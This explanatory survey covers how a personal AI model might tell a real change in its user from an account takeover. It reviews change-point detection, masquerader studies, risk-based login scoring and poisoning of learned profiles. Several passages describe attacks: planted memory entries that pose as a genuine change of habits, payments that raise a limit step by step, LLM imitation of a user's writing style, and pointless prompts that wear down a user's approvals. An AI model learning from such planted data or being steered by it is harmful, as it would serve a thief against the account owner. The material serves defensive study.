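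The gain was small because a faulty bearing vibrates so differently from a healthy one that every method caught it almost at once. Lau and Tay accept that a simpler method may be good enough in such cases. Their method is worth its added complexity when a harmful change is hard to tell from a harmless one, as it usually is with a person. But Lau and Tay could learn each of the four patterns from 12,000 readings, and nobody has a comparable recording of a thief using Maria's account.

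### Keeping a probability for every possible change point

CUSUM gives a score. Bayesian methods give a probability, which makes it easier to take base rates into account. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep track of the run length, the number of observations since the last change. Their algorithm holds a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them when an observation arrives:

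1. For each run length, it calculates how well the data since that supposed change would have predicted the new observation.
2. It multiplies the run length's probability by the result, so that run lengths which predicted badly lose ground.
3. It splits each probability in two. A share H, called the hazard, goes to the possibility that a change has just happened and the run length is back to zero. The rest goes to a run that is one observation longer.
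4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

If changes come once every 250 observations on average and are equally likely at any time, H is 1/250. The method requires only a family of patterns that includes the new one, not the new pattern itself. It assumes that the pattern after a change is independent of the one before. This is unrealistic for people, since somebody who moves house keeps most of her habits.

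Adams and MacKay tried the algorithm on well-drilling measurements, the dates of coal-mining disasters and daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975. They marked the conviction of two Nixon campaign officials, the start of the OPEC oil embargo and Nixon's resignation on their chart of the Dow. The algorithm received only the returns. It could locate changes in how widely prices swung, but Adams and MacKay had to take the events from the history of the period.

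An older Bayesian method, developed by Albert Shiryaev in the 1960s, shows how much the base rate matters. Halme and Koivunen give its formula for the probability that a change has already happened. In the payment example, if a thief takes over an account like this once every 250 days on average, the probability of a thief after a long quiet spell is about 0.6 percent. One new payee raises it to 17 percent, and another the next day raises it to 81 percent. If takeovers come once every 10,000 days (about 27 years) instead, the same two payments raise the probability to only 0.5 and then 10 percent.

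All these methods assume that the observations describe the user. Hossain and colleagues present the part of their system that evaluates new claims as a learned alternative to Adams and MacKay's method. Unlike that method, it must also determine whether the user wrote the evidence.

### Where an assistant's situation differs

*Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a change detector for assistants that compares a short-term average of a user's preferences with a long-term average and treats a wide gap as a sign of change. The assistant can then adapt its replies. A series of planted statements would produce the same gap as a real change of taste.

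Unlike a factory, an assistant may get few useful observations, and the formula b/D measures delay in observations rather than days. If the owner in the example makes payments through the assistant only once a week, and each week's evidence is as strong as a day's was before, a delay of 5 observations lasts five weeks. People choose a career too seldom for any such count to help. Messages also come in clumps. Hossain and colleagues mention a user who might send forty in an afternoon and then none for nine days. Basic CUSUM treats observations as independent, but forty messages from one bad afternoon are closer to a single observation, so a detector that counts all forty will greatly overstate the evidence.

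Adding other kinds of evidence, such as device and location, speeds up detection because the divergences of independent signals add together. But Maria's signals are not independent. Her new phone, foreign location and unusual hour all came from one trip. A detector that scores each signal separately counts that trip three times, so an ordinary holiday could set it off.

The thief's behaviour is also unknown. CUSUM requires a distribution g, but a thief has no reason to follow it. A patient thief could pay one new payee every eight days. The seven quiet days between payments would bring the score from 3.00 back to zero, so these payments alone would never set off the detector.

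When g, the distribution after the change, is unknown, statisticians commonly either search over many possible versions of it and use whichever fits the data best, or design for the version that is hardest to detect. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, take the second approach for a system that can run only one of several experiments at a time, much as an assistant might have to choose between watching payments and checking the device. They show that their algorithm keeps the worst-case detection delay as short as possible when false alarms are very rare. But their result assumes that g belongs to a known family, and if that family includes the behavior of a thief who imitates the owner almost perfectly, the worst-case delay is very long.

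Attackers can exploit the detector as well. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) separates valid drift from drift that a malicious party injects. Standard detectors check only whether new data differ enough from old data, so an attacker can cause a false alarm by injecting odd data during a stable period. Injecting it during a genuine change can make the system adapt too little, too much or in the wrong direction. Maria's assistant could face either attack. If it responds to an alarm by relearning her habits from the latest data, it may learn the thief's habits instead.

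The most serious mismatch is that one action may do all the harm. In the payment example the delay was 5 days at best, but Maria's request involves a single transfer. One new payee brings the score to 3.00, below the threshold of 4.61, so the detector raises no alarm whether Maria or a thief made the request.

Lowering the threshold to just under 3 would make the detector react to the first new payee. It would then work like Shewhart's rule. Xie and colleagues report that no other rule with the same rate of false alarms is more likely to catch a change at the moment it occurs. But the alarm would sound about every 50 days for the ordinary owner and about every four days for the house-mover. To prevent the loss, the assistant would also have to run the check before sending the money, when it would have one payment to judge and no later observations to help.

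## Updating a user profile without learning the intruder's habits

CUSUM needs a description of normal behaviour, but a person's normal behaviour changes, so a system that guards an account must keep deciding which new behaviour to add to the description. Lane and Brodley described this problem in 1998. They saw their program for Unix users as a "personal assistant" that helps one person protect one account. It had to adapt as the owner's work changed and recognise an intruder's actions without adapting to them. But its only input was a stream of commands, and it got no feedback on whether its judgements were correct.

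### How the 1998 assistant worked

The program started with a profile built from the owner's first 1,000 commands, which Lane and Brodley assumed contained no intruder. It then handled each new command in five steps:

1. It took the ten most recent commands as one sequence, keeping their names and options but leaving out file names.
2. It compared this sequence, position by position, with every sequence in the profile. Matching commands raised the similarity score, and adjacent matches raised it more. The best score found in the profile became the new sequence's similarity.
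3. It averaged the last 80 similarity values, because single values were very noisy.
4. It called the behaviour normal if the average lay between a lower and an upper threshold. The initial thresholds left 2 percent of the owner's own behaviour outside.
5. It decided whether to store the new sequence in the profile.

The averaging makes the program slow, since ten commands plus a window of 80 means a wait of about 90 commands. Lane and Brodley accepted that an intruder could do great damage in that time and aimed their program at intruders who stay longer.

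Lane and Brodley's program never stored a sequence it classified as abnormal. For normal sequences, they tried several rules. One stored them all, and another stored none, which froze the profile after the first 1,000 commands. A third favoured sequences that only just passed as normal. A fourth stored new sequences only when similarity to the profile was falling, a sign that the profile was going out of date.

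They also tried three ways of updating the thresholds. The program could recalculate them from the whole profile or from its latest 1,000 entries. It could also fit a straight line to recent similarity values and move both thresholds by the line's slope, which kept the distance between them constant.

### What the thresholds accepted and caught

Lane and Brodley used commands collected from eight people over more than a year. To imitate an attack, they added 1,000 commands from one person to the end of another's record. The table gives results for user 1's profile after 15,000 commands, with all normal sequences stored.

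| Source of the thresholds | User 1's own behaviour accepted | User 2's behaviour caught | User 4's caught | User 6's caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 80.9% | 6.9% | 55.1% | 21.5% |
| Recent window | 51.3% | 96.3% | 79.4% | 97.7% |
| Adjusted for drift | 84.2% | 17.0% | 66.8% | 95.3% |

Thresholds based on the whole history had to cover everything user 1 had ever done, so they were wide enough to let nearly all of user 2's behaviour through. The recent window gave much tighter thresholds. These caught user 2 but rejected almost half of user 1's behaviour, because they reflected user 1's past habits and did not account for how those habits were changing. Adjusting for drift did better than using the whole history in every column, but still missed 83 percent of user 2's behaviour. None of the three methods came near the intended false alarm rate of 2 percent.

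Results varied so much between people that Lane and Brodley reported typical and extreme cases instead of averages. The drift-adjusted thresholds matched or beat the whole-history ones in about 70 percent of all tests. Compared with the drift-adjusted thresholds, the recent window caught more in 68 percent of detection tests but accepted less of the owner's behaviour in 81 percent of acceptance tests.

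The choice of what to store mattered just as much, and the best rule for one person could be the worst for another. With user 2 as the owner, storing new sequences whenever similarity was falling raised acceptance of the owner's behaviour from 82.9 percent with a frozen profile to 96.5 percent. But the program then caught only 26.2 percent of user 4's behaviour, down from 96.1 percent. User 2's habits overlapped with other people's, so some hostile sequences passed as normal and entered the profile, which made it easier for later ones to get in.

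### Why an abrupt change never gets in

With user 5 as the owner, the same storage rule caused a different problem. The updated profile accepted only 57.9 percent of the owner's behaviour, against 80.8 percent for the frozen profile. Lane and Brodley traced this to storing only behaviour that the current profile already classifies as normal. If the owner's new behaviour falls outside the thresholds, the program discards all of it and keeps learning only from the old habits that remain, so the profile narrows.

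The rule is meant to keep intruders out, but it tests how far each payment exceeds the previous largest one. Suppose Maria's largest usual payment is 200 euros. Her assistant accepts any payment up to one and a half times the largest in her profile, and adds each accepted payment to the profile. Her transfer of 4,000 euros exceeds the 300-euro limit, so the assistant rejects it and leaves the profile unchanged. If she tries again every week for a year, the limit will still be 300 euros. A thief who pays 300 euros, then 450, then 675 stays within the limit each time and raises it for the next payment. By the eighth payment, the thief can send 4,000 euros.

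A profile that leaves suspicious data out of its updates can go wrong even if the owner's behaviour does not change. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, noticed that these exclusions make the remaining data look more uniform, so the recalculated thresholds tighten until ordinary variation looks like an attack. Suppose the first threshold rejects the most unusual 2 percent of the owner's behaviour, and each later threshold rejects the most unusual 2 percent of what the previous one accepted. After ten rounds, the system accepts only 0.98 to the power of ten, or 82 percent, of the owner's behaviour. The false alarm rate has risen from 2 to 18 percent, although each update was meant to keep it at 2.

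### Later attempts to catch masqueraders

In security research, a masquerader is someone who uses another person's account. Schonlau and colleagues built the test that most later work on masqueraders used. They recorded 15,000 Unix commands from each of about 70 people, chose 50 as targets, and inserted stretches of the other 20 people's commands into the targets' records. They left each target's first 5,000 commands clean for training. After that, each block of 100 commands had a 1 percent chance of starting a masquerade, and a masquerade had an 80 percent chance of continuing into the next block. The researchers who ran the detectors did not know where the masquerades were.

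In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo collected later results on the same data. The table combines some of these with some of the original results.

| Method | Masquerader's blocks caught | Owner's blocks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that few people use | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Lane and Brodley's similarity method | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| Transitions from one command to the next | 69.3% | 6.7% |
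| Naive Bayes (command frequencies), fixed profile | 66.2% | 4.6% |
| Naive Bayes, updated profile | 61.5% | 1.3% |
| Sequence alignment, updated profile | 68.6% | 1.9% |
| Eigen co-occurrence matrix (commands used near each other) | 72.3% | 2.5% |

Updating the naive Bayes profile cut false alarms by more than two-thirds and lowered the detection rate by less than five percentage points, so adapting can be worth the risk. In the original experiment, updates improved the method based on rare commands, but Lane and Brodley's method worked better without them.

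The methods that gained from updating added only some of the alarm-free blocks to the profile. The rare-command method added a block only if it also passed a second, stricter threshold. The method based on transitions waited for three alarm-free blocks in a row and added only the middle one, since a masquerade might be starting or ending in the other two.

Yung, in *Using Self-Consistent Naive-Bayes to Detect Masquerades*, used probabilities instead of either storing a new session in the user's profile or discarding it. The program estimates how likely it is that the session belongs to a masquerader, updates the profiles to reflect that estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate and the profiles are consistent. It missed 40 percent fewer attacks than the best earlier detector. An uncertain session can affect the profile a little, and the program can revise its estimate. The program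 would probably still attribute an abrupt change in behavior to a masquerader, because the change would fit the owner's profile poorly.

### A borrowed user is not a thief

In all these results, the "attack" is an innocent person's ordinary work. Schonlau and colleagues chose this as a worst case because they reasoned that a real intruder would probably behave oddly, and so be easier to tell from the user than another person working normally. It also meant that they did not have to guess what intruders do.

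The design has a more serious drawback for a system that must also recognise genuine changes. Inserting user 2's commands into user 1's record produces the same data as if user 1 had started doing user 2's job. The detector gets credit for raising an alarm in the first case but should stay silent in the second. Only the experimenter's label distinguishes the two, so a high score on this test does not show whether a detector can tell an intruder from an owner whose goals have changed. Schonlau and colleagues also found that false alarms often came in long runs. Such runs would be expected when an owner starts a new project and the profile fails to adapt, although the commands alone cannot confirm that this happened.

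Ben Salem and Stolfo objected that borrowed data contain no malicious intent, so they staged something closer to a theft. Volunteers had 15 minutes at an absent co-worker's computer to find information they could use for financial gain. The researchers expected a stranger to search widely, while owners know where their files are. For each two-minute period, their detector therefore measured the number of files opened, the number of searches made with a search tool, and the share of activity spent browsing folders. It flagged every period that contained a thief and 1.1 percent of the periods in which 18 real owners used their own computers, or about one false alarm in every three hours of use. For owners who had supplied little data, catching every thief meant a false alarm rate of 11 to 15 percent.

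Those results are much better than anything in the table, but the test was easier. The thieves all used the same laboratory machine, because none of the 18 owners would lend theirs, so some of the difference between thief and owner may have been a difference between computers. Ben Salem and Stolfo also assumed that the thief did not know the victim's habits, so the test did not cover a relative or a patient observer.

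The staged theft suggests that a system could avoid part of the updating problem by looking for signs of a stranger instead of departures from old habits. In *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling* (2019), Voris, Song and colleagues combined a behavioural profile with decoy documents placed as bait. In a study of 160 people, they reported detecting intrusions within 15 minutes with 95 percent accuracy and at most one false alarm in 40 hours of use. A decoy doesn't go out of date when the owner changes career, because the owner has no more reason to open it than before.

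Liu and Buford (2023), in *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, moved further from personal profiles. They criticised the older command collections as dated and short of real attacks, and distinguished detecting imitators from detecting suspicious commands. Their system, trained on sessions from more than 15,000 people at a large company, scores how unusual a session is compared with everybody's sessions. An assistant that worked like this could learn that bereaved people often cancel plans and send money abroad, even if Maria had never done either. But it would be worse at noticing a thief who made common requests.

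### Attackers who teach the profile

Besides trying to use an account unnoticed, an attacker can try to change what the system learns. In *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data*, Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues (2018) warn that a detector trained on data containing unnoticed attacks may later treat similar attacks as normal. They mention statistical methods that discard outliers before training. In a personal profile, these methods would also discard the first signs of a genuine change, because those are outliers too.

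In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk divide poisoning attacks into two types. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts separate false records, such as ones with changed labels. These don't usually set off a drift alarm. In a concept-based attack, the false records agree with one another and form a believable new pattern, so outlier filters miss them. Either type can disrupt adaptation to a real change, but a concept-based attack does more damage and can also cause a false alarm. It requires the attacker to know a good deal about the real data.

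A single false entry in Maria's memory would be an instance-based attack. A concept-based attack would be twenty entries that together describe a woman who has moved abroad, taken up investing and now pays a certain adviser every month. Checking the entries one by one for anything odd would not expose the attack.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to reconstruct recent data. For each new record, it measures how far the reconstruction is from the original:

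R = √[Σ(x − x̃)² + Σ(y − ỹ)²]

Here x is the record's features, y is its class label, and the marked letters are the network's reconstructions. The detector averages R over each small batch and tracks the trend from batch to batch. It signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the next one.

Two additions are meant to stop an attacker from retraining the network. The first limits how much extreme records can change its weights. The second models noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted, so they have little effect on training.

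They tested their detector on 12 data streams, half of them artificial, each with between one and nearly ten million records. For instance-based attacks they mislabeled 5 to 25 percent of records, and for concept-based attacks they inserted 10 to 100 small false patterns of 250 records each. The detector came first on all 12 streams under both types of attack. With enough false patterns, a classifier relying on any of the five standard detectors did worse than random guessing.

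On a stream of network-intrusion records, Korycki and Krawczyk's detector scored 0.83 for robustness under instance-based attacks and 0.76 under concept-based ones, while the best standard detector scored 0.69 and 0.47. They define the score as a relative loss but treat higher values as better, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Limiting extreme records helped more against isolated false labels, and the noise model helped more against false patterns. Without either addition, the network was only slightly better than the standard detectors.

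How far this carries over to a personal assistant depends on how the detector tells real drift from false. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes steadily more common in the data, while an attack is intermittent and makes up a small part of the data. That is reasonable for millions of sensor readings, but a patient attacker could plant statements about Maria for months, and these would look more like real drift than her three messages do. Their simulated attacker was also fairly crude. It changed labels at random and drew false patterns from standard data generators, but did not study the detector to find a way past it.

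### Recent work on drift and poisoning

Research published in 2026 still treats the problem as open. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks, argues that drift is permanent and partly adversarial, and that it affects both the attacks and the ordinary traffic around them.

*Online AutoML* (2026) tested whether drift alarms coincide with poisoned records in data from networks of connected devices. It used the Early Drift Detection Method, a standard detector that tracks the distance between a classifier's errors. No alarms coincided with poisoned records when the attack changed labels, and a few did when it added noise. In one of the noise tests, the detector raised 24 alarms, one of which fell on a poisoned record. Such alarms are therefore a poor guide to which memories an assistant should distrust.

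*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system with the opposite learning rule to Lane and Brodley's. Because malware (malicious software) changes quickly, the system looks for the programs that differ most from its training data, has people inspect them, and retrains on them. It can therefore learn abrupt changes, but an attacker can supply the unusual examples. In the attack studied, every planted program is harmless, correctly labelled as harmless, and carries a hidden feature that the retrained classifier is meant to associate with safety. The attacker then adds this feature to real malware.

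An attack on Maria's profile could work the same way. A thief might use her account to send five euros to a new payee, so that a large transfer later goes to a familiar payee. Checking whether each event was harmful would not prevent this, because a reviewer would correctly call the five-euro payment harmless. The assistant would have to check who made the payment before learning from it.

The malware also has to evade two models. The classifier must label it harmless, and the drift detector must not rank it among the most unusual programs, which people will inspect. Yang and colleagues found that some attacks that worked on the classifier did not work well on the drift detector, so two models built for different purposes can be harder to evade than one.

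### Supplying the missing answer

Lane and Brodley similarly suggested combining a frozen user profile with drift-adjusted thresholds, because the two gave largely uncorrelated results. In the payment example, an assistant could keep a frozen copy of Maria's profile beside the one that adapts. The thief's first payment of 300 euros would pass both. The second, of 450 euros, would pass the adaptive profile but fail the frozen one, long before the limit reached 4,000. A payment of 450 euros by Maria herself would do the same if her expenses had really risen, so a disagreement between the profiles is a reason to check, not proof of a thief.

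An assistant is better placed to check than the 1998 program was, because it can ask for evidence from outside the profile. If Maria approves the transfer to the undertaker with her fingerprint, the assistant can immediately add the undertaker to her known payees, however unusual the payment is for her. If it can't get such evidence, it can keep a record of the new behaviour without letting it change the thresholds.

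Such checks are limited, and an attacker can use them up. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that when experts can label only some of the data, false records that look new and informative waste the experts' time, even if they identify every one as false. Maria has less patience than a paid expert. If an attacker plants odd activity that makes her assistant ask ten pointless questions in a week, she may approve the eleventh without reading it.

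## Evidence that someone else is using the account

A correct password is weak evidence that the owner is logging in, because so many passwords have been stolen. According to IBM's *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026), sellers advertised more than 300,000 sets of ChatGPT login details on the dark web in 2025. These came largely from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins and other browser data from infected computers. Hurley (2026), in *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*, adds that the number was about the same as the year before, and that IBM had no sign of infostealers specifically targeting AI desktop apps.

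Hurley reports that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so the figure amounts to roughly one stolen login for every 2,700 users. It only roughly indicates how many thieves get in, because a stolen login may be out of date or its buyer may never use it. The count also misses many logins to other assistants, since people who sign in through a third party have no separate password for an infostealer to copy.

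Services therefore look at more than the password. In risk-based authentication, a service asks for extra proof of identity only when a login or action looks unusual.

### How a service scores a login

In 2016 Freeman, Jain and colleagues, in *Who Are You?*, published the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from the professional network LinkedIn. Their score compares how likely a login would be if an attacker made it with how likely it would be if the owner did. For a login with features x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the network address and the browser, the score is

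P(A|x₁)·P(x₁)/P(x₁|u,L) × P(A|x₂)·P(x₂)/P(x₂|u,L) × … × P(u|A)/P(u|L)

where u is the account, A means an attack and L a legitimate login. The factors are:

- P(A|x), the chance that a login with this address or browser is an attack. Services estimate it from records of past abuse, known as reputation data.
- P(x), the share of all logins to the service that have this address or browser.
- P(x|u,L), the share of this owner's own logins that have it.
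- P(u|A), the share of attacks that target this account. A service with no better information can assume that attackers choose accounts at random.
- P(u|L), the share of all legitimate logins that belong to this account. It is small for somebody who seldom logs in, which raises that person's score.

By Bayes' theorem, P(A|x) multiplied by P(x) is proportional to how often attackers use x. The formula leaves out the overall rate of attacks because it is the same for every login and the service can allow for it when setting the threshold. A service can also set two thresholds, letting the user in below the lower one, refusing above the upper one, and asking for more proof in between.

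The formula assumes that the features are independent and that attackers do not match their address or browser to the victim's. The second assumption fails for a thief who knows where Maria lives and what phone she has.

### A worked example with a new phone

If Maria has never used an address, its share of her logins is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues solve this by smoothing, which reserves some probability for things that have not happened yet. If Maria has logged in N times and the system allows for M unseen addresses, each unseen address gets a probability of 1/(N + M).

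In an example with invented figures, Maria has logged in 400 times. The system allows for 999,600 unseen addresses and 600 unseen browsers, so it gives her new address a probability of one in a million and her new browser one in a thousand. One in 10,000 logins to the service is an attack, and the rate is no higher for logins from that address or with that browser.

| Feature | Chance of attack | Share of all logins | Share of Maria's logins, smoothed | Result |
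|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Browser | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

If Maria logs in as often as the average user and attackers choose at random, the last factor is 1, and the score is 0.001 × 0.002, or 0.000002. Overall, one login in 10,000 is an attack. Dividing the score by that rate once for each feature gives a likelihood ratio of 200, which means an attacker is 200 times more likely than Maria to produce such a login. But because attacks are so rare, the odds are still about 50 to 1 that the login is Maria's.

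The new address's reputation can reverse that result. If one login in 100 from the address were an attack, the ratio would be 20,000 and the odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of an attack. The formula also counts the new address and the new browser separately, although both came from one trip. If the browser adds no further evidence once the service knows about the address, the original odds are about 1,000 to 1 in Maria's favour.

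Freeman and colleagues also smooth by region, so a new address from Maria's usual internet provider is less suspicious than one from a country she has never logged in from. Their first version penalized new countries too lightly. When they allowed for many more unseen addresses and browsers, the share of takeovers caught rose from 43 to 88 percent, with 10 percent of legitimate logins flagged.

### What the scores caught

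Freeman and colleagues built login histories from six months of LinkedIn data and tested the score on the next six. They had about 300,000 legitimate logins, one attack by a botnet (a network of infected computers), and accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised.

The simplest rule is to flag any login from a country new to the user. It flagged 3.7 percent of legitimate logins and 99 percent of the botnet's, but caught only 6.7 percent of the compromised accounts. LinkedIn's existing defences already checked the country, so the thieves who got past them had mostly logged in from a country the user had logged in from before.

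The best version of the score used learned weights for each factor. When it flagged 10 percent of legitimate logins, it caught 89 percent of all takeovers, including 95 percent of the botnet's logins and 77 percent of the compromised accounts. That is a large improvement on the country rule. But if one login in 10,000 were an attack, the service would still question more than 1,100 owners for every thief it caught. Freeman and colleagues call the acceptable rate of false alarms a business decision. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) says that many proposals still do little to weigh fraud losses against the burden on users.

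They also simulated attackers who knew more about their victims. The score caught 99 percent of attackers who knew only the victim's country, and 74 percent of those who also copied the victim's exact browser. Without reputation data, it caught only 19 percent of the second group. Most of the protection against well-informed attackers therefore came from the bad reputation of their IP addresses, which wouldn't help against someone using the victim's home network.

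*Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) tested the same formula on a much larger service, using a year of data from the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, 12.5 million of them successful. The researchers simulated three kinds of attacker, all with the right password. The naive attacker logs in from anywhere in the world, the second logs in from the victim's country, and the targeted attacker also uses a likely device and browser. The table gives the median number of logins per request for extra proof, for owners with 12 earlier logins.

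| Attackers stopped | Naive | Same country | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | No requests | 12 | 12 |

These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, since the average user had logged in only about four times. With so short a history, stopping 99.5 percent of any of these types of attacker meant questioning the owner at every second login. To stop 99 percent of targeted attackers, the service had to question daily users at about every fourth login, and people who logged in weekly or less often at almost every login. Someone returning to an assistant after months in hospital would probably have to prove who they are.

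Telenor's security team had also confirmed 87 real takeovers. When Wiefling and colleagues replayed these, the score could stop 78 percent of them while questioning owners at every sixth login. Stopping 90 percent required questioning owners at every login. The sample is small, but it is better evidence than simulations, and it suggests that real thieves who get in are harder to recognise than simulated ones.

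Adding attack records improved the results in the LinkedIn study but worsened them in the Telenor study, which scored each address and browser by its share of failed logins. Attackers tend to use popular browsers, so honest users of the same browsers received high scores. LinkedIn's reputation data came from its own system for scoring abuse, which may explain the difference.

### What thieves do once they are in

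Behaviour after the login is separate evidence of a takeover. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) studied hijackings of Google accounts in which a person went through the stolen account by hand. The hijackers took an average of three minutes to decide whether an account was worth exploiting. They searched the mailbox mainly for financial information. "Wire transfer" made up 14.4 percent of their searches and "bank" 11.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for "password". If the account looked promising, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes looking for ways to profit from it.

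On the day of a hijacking, the number of emails sent rose by only 25 percent, but the number of different recipients rose by 630 percent. In a sample of 575 hijacked accounts from November 2012, 15 percent had a new forwarding rule and 26 percent had a reply address set by the hijacker. Bursztein and colleagues suggest comparing a user's first actions with those of known hijackers, which avoids relying on the owner's old habits. An assistant could watch for the same things, such as questions about bank details and stored passwords or a request to export everything. But an assistant can also do the hijacker's searching in one reply, so it may have less than three minutes of behaviour to judge. An IBM specialist told Hurley that a thief may just watch what the owner types, which produces no unusual requests.

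Thieves also change their methods. The share of hijackings in which the thief changed the recovery options, such as the backup phone number, fell from 60 percent in October 2011 to 21 percent in November 2012. In the same period, Google improved its recovery process so that owners could undo such changes.

A rough calculation suggests that a user who changes their recovery details is still probably the owner. Google saw nine manual hijackings a day per million active users. Suppose that one owner in 10,000 changes their recovery details on a given day (an invented figure), and that 21 percent of hijackers do, as in 2012. The change then multiplies the odds of a hijacker by 2,100, but the odds are still about 53 to 1 in the owner's favour. Now suppose that the user also pays a new payee within the hour, and that half of the hijackers who change recovery details do this, compared with 2 percent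 of the owners who change them (also invented figures). The odds in the owner's favour fall to about 2 to 1.

A change of recovery number followed by a payment to a new recipient is much stronger evidence of a takeover than either event alone. But an owner whose phone has just been stolen abroad is likely to do both, changing the number because a thief has the old phone and then paying a hotel or repaying a stranger who lent her money. Such payments aren't rare among owners in this situation, so the payment adds little evidence of a takeover.

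The story that comes with a request for money is no better evidence of who is using the account. Hijackers in the Google study most often sent the owner's contacts a plea for help. One claimed that the family had been mugged on holiday in England and had lost their phone and cards. Another claimed to be in Spain with a sick cousin who needed a kidney transplant. The stories had credible details, urgency, a reason not to telephone and a payment method that is hard to reverse. Maria's true story has most of these features, because the hijackers were imitating real emergencies.

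### When ordinary people are too variable

*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) measures how well a profile of an account's ordinary behaviour can reveal that the account has been compromised. Its system, COMPA, models seven features of the account's messages: the hour, the application that sent them, the language, the topic, the links, the people they address and whether those people are nearby. COMPA scores each feature of a new message from 0 (normal) to 1 (never seen before). If a user has written twelve messages in English and nine in German, the language score is 0 for another English message, about 0.6 for a German one and 1 for a Russian one. COMPA then adds up the scores, giving most weight to the sending application.

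This worked well for organisations with regular habits. For 48 of 78 popular Twitter accounts, no more than 2 of the last 100 messages broke the profile. COMPA also flagged four real hijackings of well-known accounts, although Egele and colleagues had set its threshold with those cases in mind. A better test came when the restaurant chain Chipotle faked a hijacking of its own account for publicity. COMPA classified the twelve strange messages as normal because they fitted the account's habits, except that they didn't mention other users.

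Ordinary users were less predictable. Among 64,368 randomly chosen users, 4 percent of messages broke the sender's own profile. Egele and colleagues considered this far too many to act on, and noted that a user might be trying new software or taking up a new interest. For ordinary accounts, COMPA therefore looks for similar messages from many accounts and raises an alarm only if enough of them break their senders' profiles. In a group of ten similar messages, more than 77 percent must do so, while in a very large group 10 percent is enough. In three months of Twitter data, COMPA flagged 343,229 accounts this way, 3.6 percent of them wrongly.

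The company behind an assistant could use the same method. If hundreds of users suddenly ask to pay the same unfamiliar payee, that is strong evidence of an attack, even if each request is plausible. The method doesn't help detect a thief who targets one victim with a single message, and Maria's assistant can't use it because it can't see other people's accounts.

COMPA did worst on the Twitter account of the *Guardian* newspaper, where 47 of the last 100 messages did not fit the account's profile. Egele and colleagues suspect that several people ran the account, each with their own software and style. A couple who share a tablet, or a carer who types for someone with poor eyesight, would cause the same problem.

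### Whether the writing sounds like the owner

Authorship verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts, by comparing habits of wording and punctuation. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) reports an attempt to defeat such tests by having GPT-4o imitate those habits. The model rewrote emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, following four kinds of instruction that ranged from a single sentence to a detailed role with a checklist. The imitations failed to get past established verification methods. Some methods rejected them more reliably than genuine texts by another person, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than people do.

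Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their consistent style. Each model read three reviews by one person, each about 700 words long, and imitated that person's style in a new review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its style was close enough to the originals to pass as the same person's work. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 percent of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 percent. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

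Gemini's success came largely from copying. With the simpler instructions, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples. The same comparison between two sets of each reviewer's own texts found only 58. Gupta and Ishihara distinguish this from real imitation of style, but a thief could use either. Anyone inside Maria's account has fourteen months of her messages to copy from. A service could catch crude copying by checking for repeated sentences.

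These results cover attackers who make little effort. Gupta and Ishihara cite an earlier study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models succeeded up to 78 percent of the time. Their own test used models available in January 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Writing style is still some evidence of who is using the account, but a match is weaker evidence than it was when a thief had to imitate the owner by hand.

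A mismatch can also have innocent causes. Maria may be dictating, writing in a second language, or too upset to punctuate. She may have asked another AI model to draft the message, in which case a verification system could reject it for the same reason that it rejects imitations. Her three requests may also be too short to judge. They would fit in two lines, whereas the reviews ran to hundreds of words and each questioned sample in Zeng and Nini's Twitter test had 500 tokens.

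### Innocent explanations for each sign

| Evidence of a takeover | Innocent events that produce it |
|---|---|
| New country, network or time of day | Travel, a house move, a stay in hospital |
| New device or browser | A stolen or broken phone, a software update |
| Changed recovery details, then a new payee | Theft of the owner's phone, a separation |
| Searches for bank details and passwords | An executor settling an estate, a carer paying bills |
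| Export of the whole history | A move to another assistant, an executor keeping records |
| Different writing style | A carer typing, dictation, grief, a message drafted by AI |
| Several patterns of use in one account | A shared household device or family account |

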